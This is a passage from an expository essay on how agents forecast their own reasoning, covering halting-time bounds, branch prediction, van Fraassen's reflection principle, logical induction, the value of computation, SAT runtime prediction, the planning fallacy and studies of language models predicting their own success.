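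Hamkins and Miasnikov proved a result of this kind for machines whose head can fall off the end of the tape. They caution that such results depend heavily on what counts as a program. If every string of characters counted as a C++ program, almost all programs would contain errors that stop them from running. A procedure that only checked for these errors would then settle almost every case, but it would be useless for the programs people want to run.

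Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, ask how likely a program is to halt if it has already run for a long time. They assume a computable probability distribution over running times. Under any such distribution, very late times have a low total probability, so one can calculate a time after which the chance of halting is below any chosen threshold.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the chosen distribution. In the paper's main example, the probability of a running time at least halves with each extra step. After 20 steps plus a constant that depends on the machine, the chance that a program will still halt is supposedly less than one in a million, however long the program is. The agent in the running example always answers after a million steps. Unless that constant is enormous, an observer using this distribution would wrongly conclude that the agent was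 almost certain never to answer.

Calude and Stay also give an argument that doesn't need the assumption. Suppose an N-bit program halts after t steps. Adding a short instruction to count the steps makes a program that outputs t, so t has a description only slightly longer than N bits. Most large numbers have no description that short. They deduce that an N-bit program still running after 2^(2N + 2c + 1) steps can't halt at any later time that is typical in this sense, where c is a small constant that depends on the machine.

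This is a real restriction, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular program will halt. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they can halt at no more than 2^N different times. Even if they all halt, those times are a tiny fraction of all later times. The threshold is also too high to reach for all but very short programs. With c = 2, it is about 34 million steps for a 10-bit program and about 5 × 10^61 for a 100-bit one. Calude and Stay mention a 3,484-bit program that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem about primes, is false. They consider it hopeless to run such programs for long enough.

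The choice of machine matters here too. A universal machine could have the Goldbach program built in and start it on a one-bit command, which would make the threshold tiny. Another could waste a huge number of steps on each instruction. Calude and Stay conclude that the machine has to be "honest" about the time it takes, but they don't define this formally.

For short programs, direct testing can give a much lower cutoff than the general formula. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, by Calude, Dinneen and Shu, examines every program of up to 84 bits for one machine. They ran each program for up to 100 instructions and proved that all those still running would never halt. The general formula gives a threshold of more than 10^50 steps for programs of this length. The proof covers only this machine and these programs, so the 100-instruction cutoff may not hold for longer ones.

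### How processors predict their own next steps

Computer processors forecast their own computation billions of times a second. A processor starts new instructions before it has finished earlier ones, but at a conditional branch, the next instruction depends on a test whose result may not be available yet. The processor predicts whether the program will take the branch and continues on that basis without waiting for the result. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and returns to the branch.

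A basic branch predictor keeps a table of two-bit counters, each with a value from 0 to 3. When the program reaches a branch, the predictor looks up that branch's counter and predicts "taken" if the value is 2 or 3. It then raises the counter by one, to a maximum of 3, if the program takes the branch, and lowers it by one, to a minimum of 0, if not. A table of 4,096 counters needs only one kilobyte.

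Suppose a loop ends with a branch that the program takes nine times in a row and then doesn't take. The counter stays at 2 or 3, so it predicts "taken" every time and is right 90% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the most common outcome. A predictor that also records the last nine outcomes can learn that the branch is not taken after nine taken branches, and then gets every prediction right. Aaronson's program for guessing key presses used recent history similarly.

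In 1993, Scott McFarling reported that a table of simple counters predicted conditional branches with at most 93.5% accuracy on a standard set of test programs. Combining counters with a predictor that used recent history raised this to 98.1%, eliminating about 70% of the errors. Many later designs belong to a family called TAGE, which compares histories of several lengths. At a 2016 competition, a 64-kilobyte TAGE predictor by André Seznec made about four errors per 1,000 instructions, which is about 97.6% accuracy if one instruction in six is a conditional branch. This figure isn't directly comparable with McFarling's because the test programs were different.

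*Branch Prediction Is Not a Solved Problem* (Lin and Tarsa, 2019) traces the remaining errors of a predictor from this family to two sources. Some branches run too rarely for the predictor to learn them. A few others run often but are still hard to predict. Giving the predictor more memory doesn't fix most of the errors.

Binary search shows why a branch can be hard to predict. To find a random item in a sorted list of a million, a program compares it with the middle item, discards half the list, and repeats this about 20 times. Each comparison is about equally likely to go either way, whatever the results of the earlier ones. The outcome depends on which item the program is looking for, and a table of past branches contains no information about that.

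The program can't read the processor's prediction, so it can't do the opposite. The prediction isn't perfectly hidden, though. The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, recovered secret data from traces left in the processor's memory cache by instructions it had run because of a wrong prediction.

Branch prediction works so well partly because it looks only a short way ahead. If each prediction is 98% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of predicting 100 branches in a row correctly is 13%. A deliberation of a million instructions might contain 167,000 branches, and the predictor would get about 3,300 of them wrong. The processor can correct each error soon after it happens because it is running the whole deliberation anyway, which a forecaster with 1% of the computation can't do.

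## Beliefs about what one will later believe

An agent that can't tell what it will conclude can still assign a probability to each possible conclusion. When the conclusions are degrees of belief, these probabilities must be consistent with the agent's current beliefs, which limits what it can forecast.

### The reflection principle

Suppose an engineer is 70% confident that a design is sound. She will spend the afternoon checking the calculations, and she expects to end the day either 90% or 30% confident. How likely is each?

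The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule in 1984 that answers this. His reflection principle tells an agent to treat her own future beliefs as reliable. Let P₀ stand for her present probabilities, P₁ for her probabilities at some later time, and A for any statement. Then, for every number r,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

The vertical bar means "given that". If the engineer supposes that she will be 90% confident tonight, then on that supposition she should be 90% confident now.

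Her present belief therefore has to equal her expected future belief. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P₀(A) = Σ P₀(P₁(A) = r) × P₀(A | P₁(A) = r)

where the sum runs over every belief r that she might end up with. The principle lets us replace the last factor with r:

P₀(A) = Σ P₀(P₁(A) = r) × r

The right-hand side is the average of her possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. If q is the chance that she ends the day at 90%, then 0.7 = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), so q is 2/3.

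The engineer's confidence is twice as likely to rise as to fall, but a rise would be 20 points and a fall would be 40, so the average change is zero. If she expected it to rise on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident. A coherent agent who accepts the principle can't foresee the average direction of her revisions, but she may know much else about them. The engineer knows the date and subject of this one, and that its average size will be about 27 points. If the check were certain to settle the matter, she would end at 100% with probability 0.7 and at 0% with probability 0.3, and the average size would be 42 points, the largest possible when starting from 70%.

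A good forecast of a future belief also changes the present one. Suppose that after ten minutes with the calculations, the engineer is 95% sure she will end the day at 90%, and otherwise expects to end it at 30%. She can't stay at 70%, because her expected future belief is now 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. In ten minutes she has moved most of the way from 70% to the 90% she expects to reach by working all afternoon.

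### When later beliefs deserve less trust

The principle fails for agents who expect their judgement to get worse. Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, criticised it using the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take the drug tomorrow should not think that they will probably be able to fly, even supposing they will feel sure of it.

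Forgetting is a more common exception. A man who ate eggs this morning is certain now that he did. In a year he will have forgotten, and if he eats eggs on 30% of mornings, he will give a probability of about 30% to having eaten them today. He can foresee the direction and size of this revision, but he has no reason to make it now.

In both cases the agent expects to change her beliefs other than by conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that one's new probability for a statement should be one's old probability for it given the new evidence. An agent who is sure she will follow this rule automatically satisfies the reflection principle. Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who knew he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning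 and other favourable changes of belief, which excludes changes caused by drugs or forgetting.

Often a later belief deserves only partial trust. The engineer may suspect that she approves designs too readily when she is tired, in which case expecting to be 90% confident this evening might justify only 80% confidence now. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) treats our past and future selves as advisers who fall between gurus, to whom we should defer entirely, and fools, whom we should ignore. The philosopher R. A. Briggs distinguishes this kind of self-doubt from incoherence, since someone who believes that she holds contradictory beliefs may only be mistaken about herself, without actually believing a contradiction.

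Van Fraassen originally defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which tries to show that anyone who breaks a rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the engineer is now 70% confident that the design is sound, and certain that she will be 80% confident tonight. She would accept £70 now for a bet that pays £100 if the design is sound, and pay £80 to buy it back tonight. She would lose £10 whether or not the design is sound.

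This loss is certain only if she is right about what she will believe tonight. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the general argument also depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, an agent who breaks the reflection principle faces no sure loss if her beliefs obey the probability axioms and she updates by conditionalization. A bookmaker can also guarantee a profit by betting with two people who disagree, and nobody concludes that one of them must be irrational. Van Fraassen's 1995 defence of the principle did not rely on Dutch books.

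### Predicting a better reasoner

If more thinking improves an agent's judgement, its later self will reason better than it does now. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that one can't fully predict a better reasoner. He called the resulting state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

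*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves. They could still predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed.

Someone who doesn't know which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make can give each a probability of 5%. A hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that surprises the observer is probably a good one they missed if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did. An agent can likewise be unsure what it will conclude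 after an hour's thought and still expect the conclusion to be better than any it could reach now.

The argument is strict when the forecasts are perfect and arrive before the agent has to answer, and when only the answers matter. It can also be made exact for imperfect forecasts. Suppose the agent in the running example is right 90% of the time after a million steps of deliberation, and no method available to it is right more than 80% of the time after 10,000 steps. If it can forecast its later answer within those 10,000 steps, it can give the forecast as its answer, and that answer must be wrong at least 20% of the time. It is wrong only when the forecast fails to match the later answer or the later answer is wrong, and the later answer is wrong 10% of the time. The forecast must therefore fail to match the later answer at least 10% of the time. In general, the forecast's error rate is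 at least as large as the improvement in accuracy that further thinking brings.

This limit is often high. If the full deliberation improves the agent's accuracy by only one percentage point, the argument allows forecasts that are 99% accurate, but it doesn't guarantee them, since two methods can be equally reliable and still disagree often.

The argument also doesn't rule out perfect forecasts that take far less computation than the thinking they predict. The decider that multiplies two numbers to see whether the product is even can be predicted from their final digits, but this shows only that it gained nothing by multiplying. *Vingean uncertainty* allows a similar exception in simple, closed domains, where the best play may already be known. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a superhuman player is easy to predict.

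"Reasoning as well" is also a loose description of what a predictor can do. Someone can correctly forecast that a mathematician will prove a conjecture without having the proof. A predictor that forecasts nearly all of a chess player's moves correctly may still play much worse than the player, because a single wrong move can lose the game.

### Putting a price on unproved statements

The engineer makes no new observations during the afternoon, so her uncertainty is logical, and standard probability theory does not allow for it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so under probability theory she must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

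Demski and Garrabrant explain why it works badly to start instead with a computable set of probabilities and update it whenever the agent finds a proof. No computable probabilities are consistent with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic, and as the agent updates on more proofs, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling down.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, set a weaker standard. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. A price of 70 cents represents a belief of 70%. The market has three other elements:

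- A deductive process slowly publishes proved statements. For example, on day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that issues an order each day to buy or sell shares at the current prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce the order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.
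- A trader's orders may depend on present and past prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of true and false to statements that is consistent, by simple logic, with what the deductive process has published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader risks a finite amount and can gain without bound.

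For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than about $5 and gains 50 cents every day after that.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor and prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm considers more traders each day, keeps each within a budget, and combines their orders into those of a single trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with prices, by the same fixed-point theorem that guarantees correct forecasts for agents with continuous reactions.

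A market can lose to a trader with unlimited time and still meet the logical induction criterion. An ordinary Dutch book argument requires protection even against a bookmaker who knows every logical fact.

### Learning a pattern before the computation finishes

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For any particular input n, one can prove it by running the program, but the run might not finish until long after day n. Writing down the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes hardly any time.

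Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns such patterns. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be statements that a program can write down efficiently, all of which have proofs. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1

The price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If these prices fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the deductive process to publish a proof, and then repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than about a dollar, so it would exploit the market. The criterion sets no time limit, so this holds even though the trader might have to wait centuries between purchases.

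The statements can give different answers. For each question in a long series put to the multiplying decider, we can quickly tell from the final digits whether to write "the decider will answer yes" or "the decider will answer no". All the statements written this way are true, and running the decider proves them, so the inductor's prices for them approach $1. In the long run, the inductor closes the whole gap between the 75% baseline and perfect accuracy without being told the rule about final digits.

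When no quick rule predicts the answers, the inductor learns their frequencies. For example, if no efficient method can identify which very late digits of π are more likely than usual to be 7, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This price is well calibrated but no more informative than the baseline.

The inductor also learns how statements relate to one another. For the slow program, the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" eventually add up to about $1, even while it is unclear which is true.

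Similar results hold for running times. For any efficiently generated series of programs that all halt, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth program halting approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program would take far longer. If no program in the series halts, the inductor may never become certain of this, because there may be no proof. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to the nth program halting within f(n) steps approaches zero. These results don't contradict the halting theorem, because there is no day by which the inductor has to be right about every program.

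### What a logical inductor can know about itself

A logical inductor is a program, so statements about its own prices are mathematical statements, and it assigns them prices too. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about these prices, each for an efficiently generated sequence of statements φₙ.

The introspection theorem concerns present beliefs. Choose a range for each day, from aₙ to bₙ, and a small margin δₙ that shrinks to zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

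- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ

Suppose the range is 60% to 80% and the margin is one percentage point. If the inductor gives φₙ a probability of 70%, it is nearly certain that this probability is in the range, and if it gives φₙ 85%, it is nearly certain that this probability is outside the range. The theorem guarantees neither at 60.5%, because that is within one point of the range's lower end.

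The margin matters for statements that refer to their own probability. Let χₙ be a statement that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below p on day n:

χₙ ↔ (Pₙ(χₙ) < p)

With p = 0.8, any price below 80 cents makes the statement true and worth $1, and any other price makes it false and worthless. It works like the defiant agent that chooses A only when the forecast for A is low. The paradox resistance theorem states that

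Pₙ(χₙ) → p

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, you have a reason to lose that confidence, and once you lose it, you have a reason to regain it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show. The inductor's price is likewise extremely close to 80 cents. Because traders' trades must vary continuously with the price, they can't react fully to which side of 80 cents it is on, and no efficient trader can profit reliably from the difference. Anyone with enough computing power can still calculate the price exactly and find out whether χₙ was true.

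The next theorem is about later beliefs. Let m be a later day that depends on n, such as n² or 2ⁿ. The inductor's expectation of an unknown number X between 0 and 1 is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")]

This is the usual average, calculated in steps of 1/n. The theorem of no expected net update is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)")

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides approaches zero as n grows. What the inductor believes now is close to what it expects to believe later. This is the consequence that we derived from van Fraassen's principle, but here nobody has to assume the principle, and the later belief comes from further computation and proofs. If the inductor gives φₙ a probability of 0.7 on a late enough day and is sure that further thought will lead to 0.9 or 0.3, it gives 0.9 a probability of about 2/3.

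The self-trust theorem comes closer to the principle itself. Roughly, it is

Eₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. If the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of φₙ, then on that supposition it is already at least about 95% confident, even if it currently considers φₙ unlikely.

The exact version replaces the condition "Pₘ(φₙ) > p" with a gradual switch S. The switch is 0 when the later price is at most p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the later price is p + δ, for some small δ. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it isn't. Then

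Eₙ("1(φₙ) × S") ≳ p × Eₙ("S")

Dividing both sides by Eₙ("S"), where it isn't zero or vanishingly small, gives the rough version. The theorem would be false with a sharp switch. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 0.5 on day m. If the inductor supposes that this probability will be exactly 0.5, then φₙ is false under that supposition, and the inductor should give it a probability near zero. This is an exception to van Fraassen's principle that doesn't involve drugs or forgetting. If the inductor supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5.

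*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical inductors as strongly trusting their own reasoning. That trust is in a mathematical object, Pₘ, the price the algorithm defines for day m. A computer running the algorithm could overheat or lose part of its memory before then and report a different price. The theorem does not justify trusting that report, so Christensen's exceptions still apply to any physical agent.

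### How long it takes and what it costs

All these results are asymptotic. They describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit, and they give no day by which the error falls below, say, 1%. The market still satisfies the criterion even if one replaces all its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, so a logical inductor could be wrong about itself for that long without violating any of these theorems.

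The algorithm also needs a great deal of computation and uses it inefficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Some of this computation is unavoidable, because no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could also calculate its prices in polynomial time, work out whether the self-referring statement χₙ was true, and trade accordingly. With p = 0.8, the trader would gain about 20 cents by buying when χₙ was true and about 80 cents by selling when it was false. If it waited for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it would risk little and gain without limit. A logical inductor therefore needs more computation than any of the traders it is protected against.

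None of the theorems guarantees any particular accuracy for a given ratio of forecasting computation to deliberation computation. If successive deliberations get longer fast enough, the inductor's total computation by day n becomes a vanishing fraction of the nth deliberation, and its forecasts still become almost perfect when the answers follow a pattern. But the agent in the running example always deliberates for a million steps, while the inductor's computation keeps growing, so forecasting soon takes more computation than deliberating.

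The logical induction algorithm also doesn't concentrate its computation on the statements that matter for a decision. An agent with 10,000 steps to spare would have to choose which of its future conclusions to think about, and it provides no method for choosing.

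## Deciding whether to think: forecasts of length, success and value

Logical induction has no method for choosing what to think about, but Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed one in 1991. Their theory of rational metareasoning treats each computation as an action that has a benefit but uses time or other resources. An agent applying the theory has to forecast how much further thinking would improve its decision, and often also how long the thinking will take and whether it will succeed. It can make these forecasts without knowing what it will conclude.

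### The value of a computation

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an agent with beliefs b that would choose the action a with the highest expected utility, U(a | b). A computation c would change its beliefs to b′, and the agent knows only how likely each possible b′ is. The value of the computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

The first term is the expected utility of choosing after the computation, averaged over the possible b′, and the second is the expected utility of choosing now. The agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops thinking when no computation has a positive value.

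The engineer in the previous section is 70% confident in a design. She expects an afternoon of checking to raise her confidence to 90% with probability 2/3 or lower it to 30% with probability 1/3. Suppose that approving an unsound design or rejecting a sound one is a loss of 100, and the time spent checking is a loss of 5. If she decides now, she approves the design, with an expected loss of 30. If she checks first, she either approves it at 90% confidence, with an expected loss of 10, or rejects it at 30%, with an expected loss of 30. Weighted by probability, these average about 16.7, so checking reduces her expected loss by 13.3, or by 8.3 after subtracting the 5 for her time.

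If she expected to end the day at either 90% or 60%, she would approve the design in both cases. Her expected loss would still be 30, so the check would waste 5. A computation has positive value only if it might change the agent's choice, however much the agent would learn from it.

This formula accounts for only the next computation. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), Russell and Wefald's definition also includes the net benefit of continuing to think optimally afterwards. Suppose the engineer would reject the design only if two checks both found faults. The first check can't change her decision by itself, so the formula gives it a negative value, even if doing both checks would be well worthwhile.

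Calculating the full value of a computation can take more computation than it saves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) warns that an agent that already reasons well will often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same solution after more computation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a partial remedy from Russell and Wefald, who worked out parts of the metareasoning in advance so that a system could quickly estimate how a single computation would affect what it intended to do. Both this method and a trained predictor do much of the work before the first forecast.

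### When a forecast can replace the thinking

The calculation is simpler for an agent that can forecast its own conclusion with little computation. Suppose a wrong choice loses the agent 100 points, and deliberating loses it 5 but always leads to the right choice. If the forecast is 99% accurate, acting on it loses 1 point on average, less than deliberating would, so the agent should act on the forecast. If the forecast is only 60% accurate, acting on it loses 40 points on average, so the agent should deliberate.

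In general, if the forecast has accuracy q, a wrong choice loses L and deliberation costs C, the agent should think when

(1 − q) × L > C

Here the break-even accuracy is 95%. If a wrong choice lost 10,000, even a 99% accurate forecast would leave an expected loss of 100, so thinking would be worthwhile.

Deliberation can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose it gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and the forecast matches it 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. The forecast is then right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. Deliberation is right 16 percentage points more often, so it saves 16 instead of the 40 it would save if it were always right.

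As the previous section showed, further thinking improves accuracy by no more than the forecast's error rate. At these stakes, a 99% forecast is therefore still a good reason to stop thinking. A 60% forecast shows only that further thinking may well change the answer, possibly for the worse.

More thinking doesn't always help language models either. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning before it labelled statements about climate science. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a limit of 64 to 192 tokens, and fell back to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. On this test, raising the limit from the best setting to the maximum had negative value even before counting the extra computation.

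### Why an efficient agent seems unpredictable to itself

Now suppose the agent faces 1,000 questions with the original stakes, and its deliberation is always right. Its forecasts are 99% accurate on 900 questions and 60% accurate on the other 100, and it knows which questions are which. Overall, it forecasts 891 + 60 = 951 answers correctly, an accuracy of 95.1%. But it deliberates only on the 100 hard questions, where its forecasts are 60% accurate.

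If yes and no are equally common in both groups, the forecasts close 90% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy overall, but only 20% of it on the questions the agent thinks about. Anyone who compares the forecasts with the conclusions the agent actually reaches, including the agent itself, will find that it predicts itself badly. The other 900 deliberations never happen, so nobody sees how accurate those forecasts were. This selection effect is a result of using the forecasts well:

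| Policy | Cost of thinking | Expected loss from wrong choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate on every question | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Act on every forecast | 0 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Deliberate only on the 100 hard questions | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |

The saving depends on knowing how reliable each forecast is. An agent that knew only that the forecasts were 95.1% accurate overall would expect to lose 4.9 per question by acting on one. That is slightly less than it would lose by thinking, so it would never think, and it would lose 4,900 in total.

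An efficient agent can't easily check this knowledge, because it never tests the forecasts it trusts. It could deliberate on 45 of the 900 easy questions, chosen at random, using 225 units of computation. If the forecasts were only 80% accurate, it would find about nine errors. But the sample is too small to distinguish 99% accuracy from 97%.

The example also assumes that forecasts add nothing to the total and don't affect the deliberation. If each forecast added 0.05, or 1% of what a deliberation adds, the total would rise only from 1,400 to 1,450. If each added more than 3.6, or 72% of what a deliberation adds, the agent would do better to deliberate on every question without forecasting.

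Finally, this assumes that the stakes are the same for every question. If they vary, the agent will also think about some highly predictable questions because a wrong choice would cause a large loss. The selection effect is therefore strongest when thinking takes a lot of resources compared with the loss from a wrong choice.

### Predicting how long a solver will run

So far the agent has known how long deliberation would take, but often it has to forecast this too. Computer scientists have developed practical ways to forecast the running time of programs that solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT. These programs take a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and determine whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Some formulas take a fraction of a second, and others of similar size take days.

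*SATzilla* (2011) describes a system that chooses between solvers using "empirical hardness models", which predict a solver's running time from features of the formula and the solver's past performance, with little computation. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2015) reports that SATzilla predicted the running times of seven solvers and then ran the one it predicted would be fastest. SATzilla won numerous medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. The models used ridge regression, according to *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011). This method predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features, and penalises large weights so that the model doesn't fit noise in its training data.

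Some of the features are simple, such as the size of the formula. Others come from short trial runs or from Donald Knuth's estimate of the size of a search tree. A solver that searches by trial and error explores a tree of partial solutions. Knuth's method follows one random path to its end and multiplies the numbers of branches at each point along the way. If there are two branches at each of 20 points, the estimate is 2^20, or about a million, end points.

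The average of these estimates over many random paths approaches the true number. If a random path has a 1 in N chance of reaching an end point, a path that reaches it gives an estimate of N, so each end point adds one to the average. A single estimate can still be far off if some parts of the tree are much deeper than others.

*The Fractal Dimension of SAT Formulas* (2013) reports that SATzilla allowed about 90 seconds for computing features and about 900 seconds for solving a formula, a ratio of 10%. But if a solver can finish a formula in one second, computing the features could take longer than solving it. SATzilla therefore first predicts how long computing the features will take.

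SATzilla could have won its medals without predicting times accurately. If one solver would take 10 seconds and another 1,000, predictions that are wrong by a factor of five in either direction still identify the faster one. Although no general method can predict when every program will halt, SATzilla had to predict running times for only seven known solvers, on the kinds of formulas that people give them.

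### People's forecasts of their own tasks

People often expect to finish their own projects sooner than they do. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy, the belief that one's project will go as planned even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared students' forecasts with when they finished:

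| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| School projects, first group | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 0.36 |
| Other projects, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 0.48 |
| School projects, second group | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 0.81 |

The averages leave out students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped recording, so the true delays were longer. The thesis students predicted they would take an average of 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as possible, which was still a week too short. In the second study, students were 74% sure they would finish their school projects by the predicted time, but only 37% did.

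These forecasts were biased but informative. A correlation of 0.77 means that students who predicted a later date generally finished later. Multiplying every thesis forecast by 1.64 would have removed the average error without affecting the correlation. To make this correction, an agent needs to keep and use a record of its past forecasts.

People mostly don't use their past experience when forecasting how long their own projects will take. Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while making such forecasts. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the project and only 7% about past projects. In another study, the optimistic bias disappeared when students had to connect relevant past experiences to their forecast. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of past experience, and overestimated the time. Lloyd's wife similarly used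 his past behaviour to predict his lunch order.

The studies measured calendar days, not hours of work, so some of the delay probably comes from other demands on the students' time. In the second study, the students' completion times correlated at 0.82 with their deadlines, but their forecasts correlated at only 0.23. *Backward planning* notes that later research has found that people underestimate how long many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks will take.

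### Will a language model succeed?

A forecast of success can help an agent decide whether to start a task. Work on this with language models goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, the model generated 30 answers, and the share that were correct became the training target. An extra output gives the forecast at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer. The forecast takes very little computation, although generating 30 answers per question adds to the computation needed for training.

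They measured the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so a forecaster can rank tasks perfectly and still give probabilities that are all far too high.

On new trivia questions, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864, with good calibration. On a different task, completing passages of text, it reached only 0.606. Adding examples of that task to the training raised this to 0.853. The forecasts also responded to new information. When the researchers asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the forecast rose from 18% to 78% if they put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

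Such forecasts might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average forecast was 46% for questions that only it got right and 41% for questions that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. The forecasts therefore reflected each model's own abilities to some extent, but probably reflected general difficulty more.

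More recent studies have mostly asked models with no special training to state their chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this for 1,140 short programming tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast above its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at ranking, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

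Barkan and colleagues also offered the models contracts that paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. They selected the tasks so that each model could solve about half. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting or declining every contract, and one with perfect forecasts would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models' decisions were close to rational given their forecasts, but they overestimated their chances of success and so accepted too many contracts.

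Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from the results of earlier contracts to accept only about half of new ones, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet 3.5's ranking of the tasks didn't improve, so it gained by being more cautious, not by learning which tasks it could do.

Overconfidence can lead to too much thinking or too little. An agent that overestimates its chance of success will start long deliberations that fail, while one that overestimates the accuracy of its quick forecasts will act on them when it should think.

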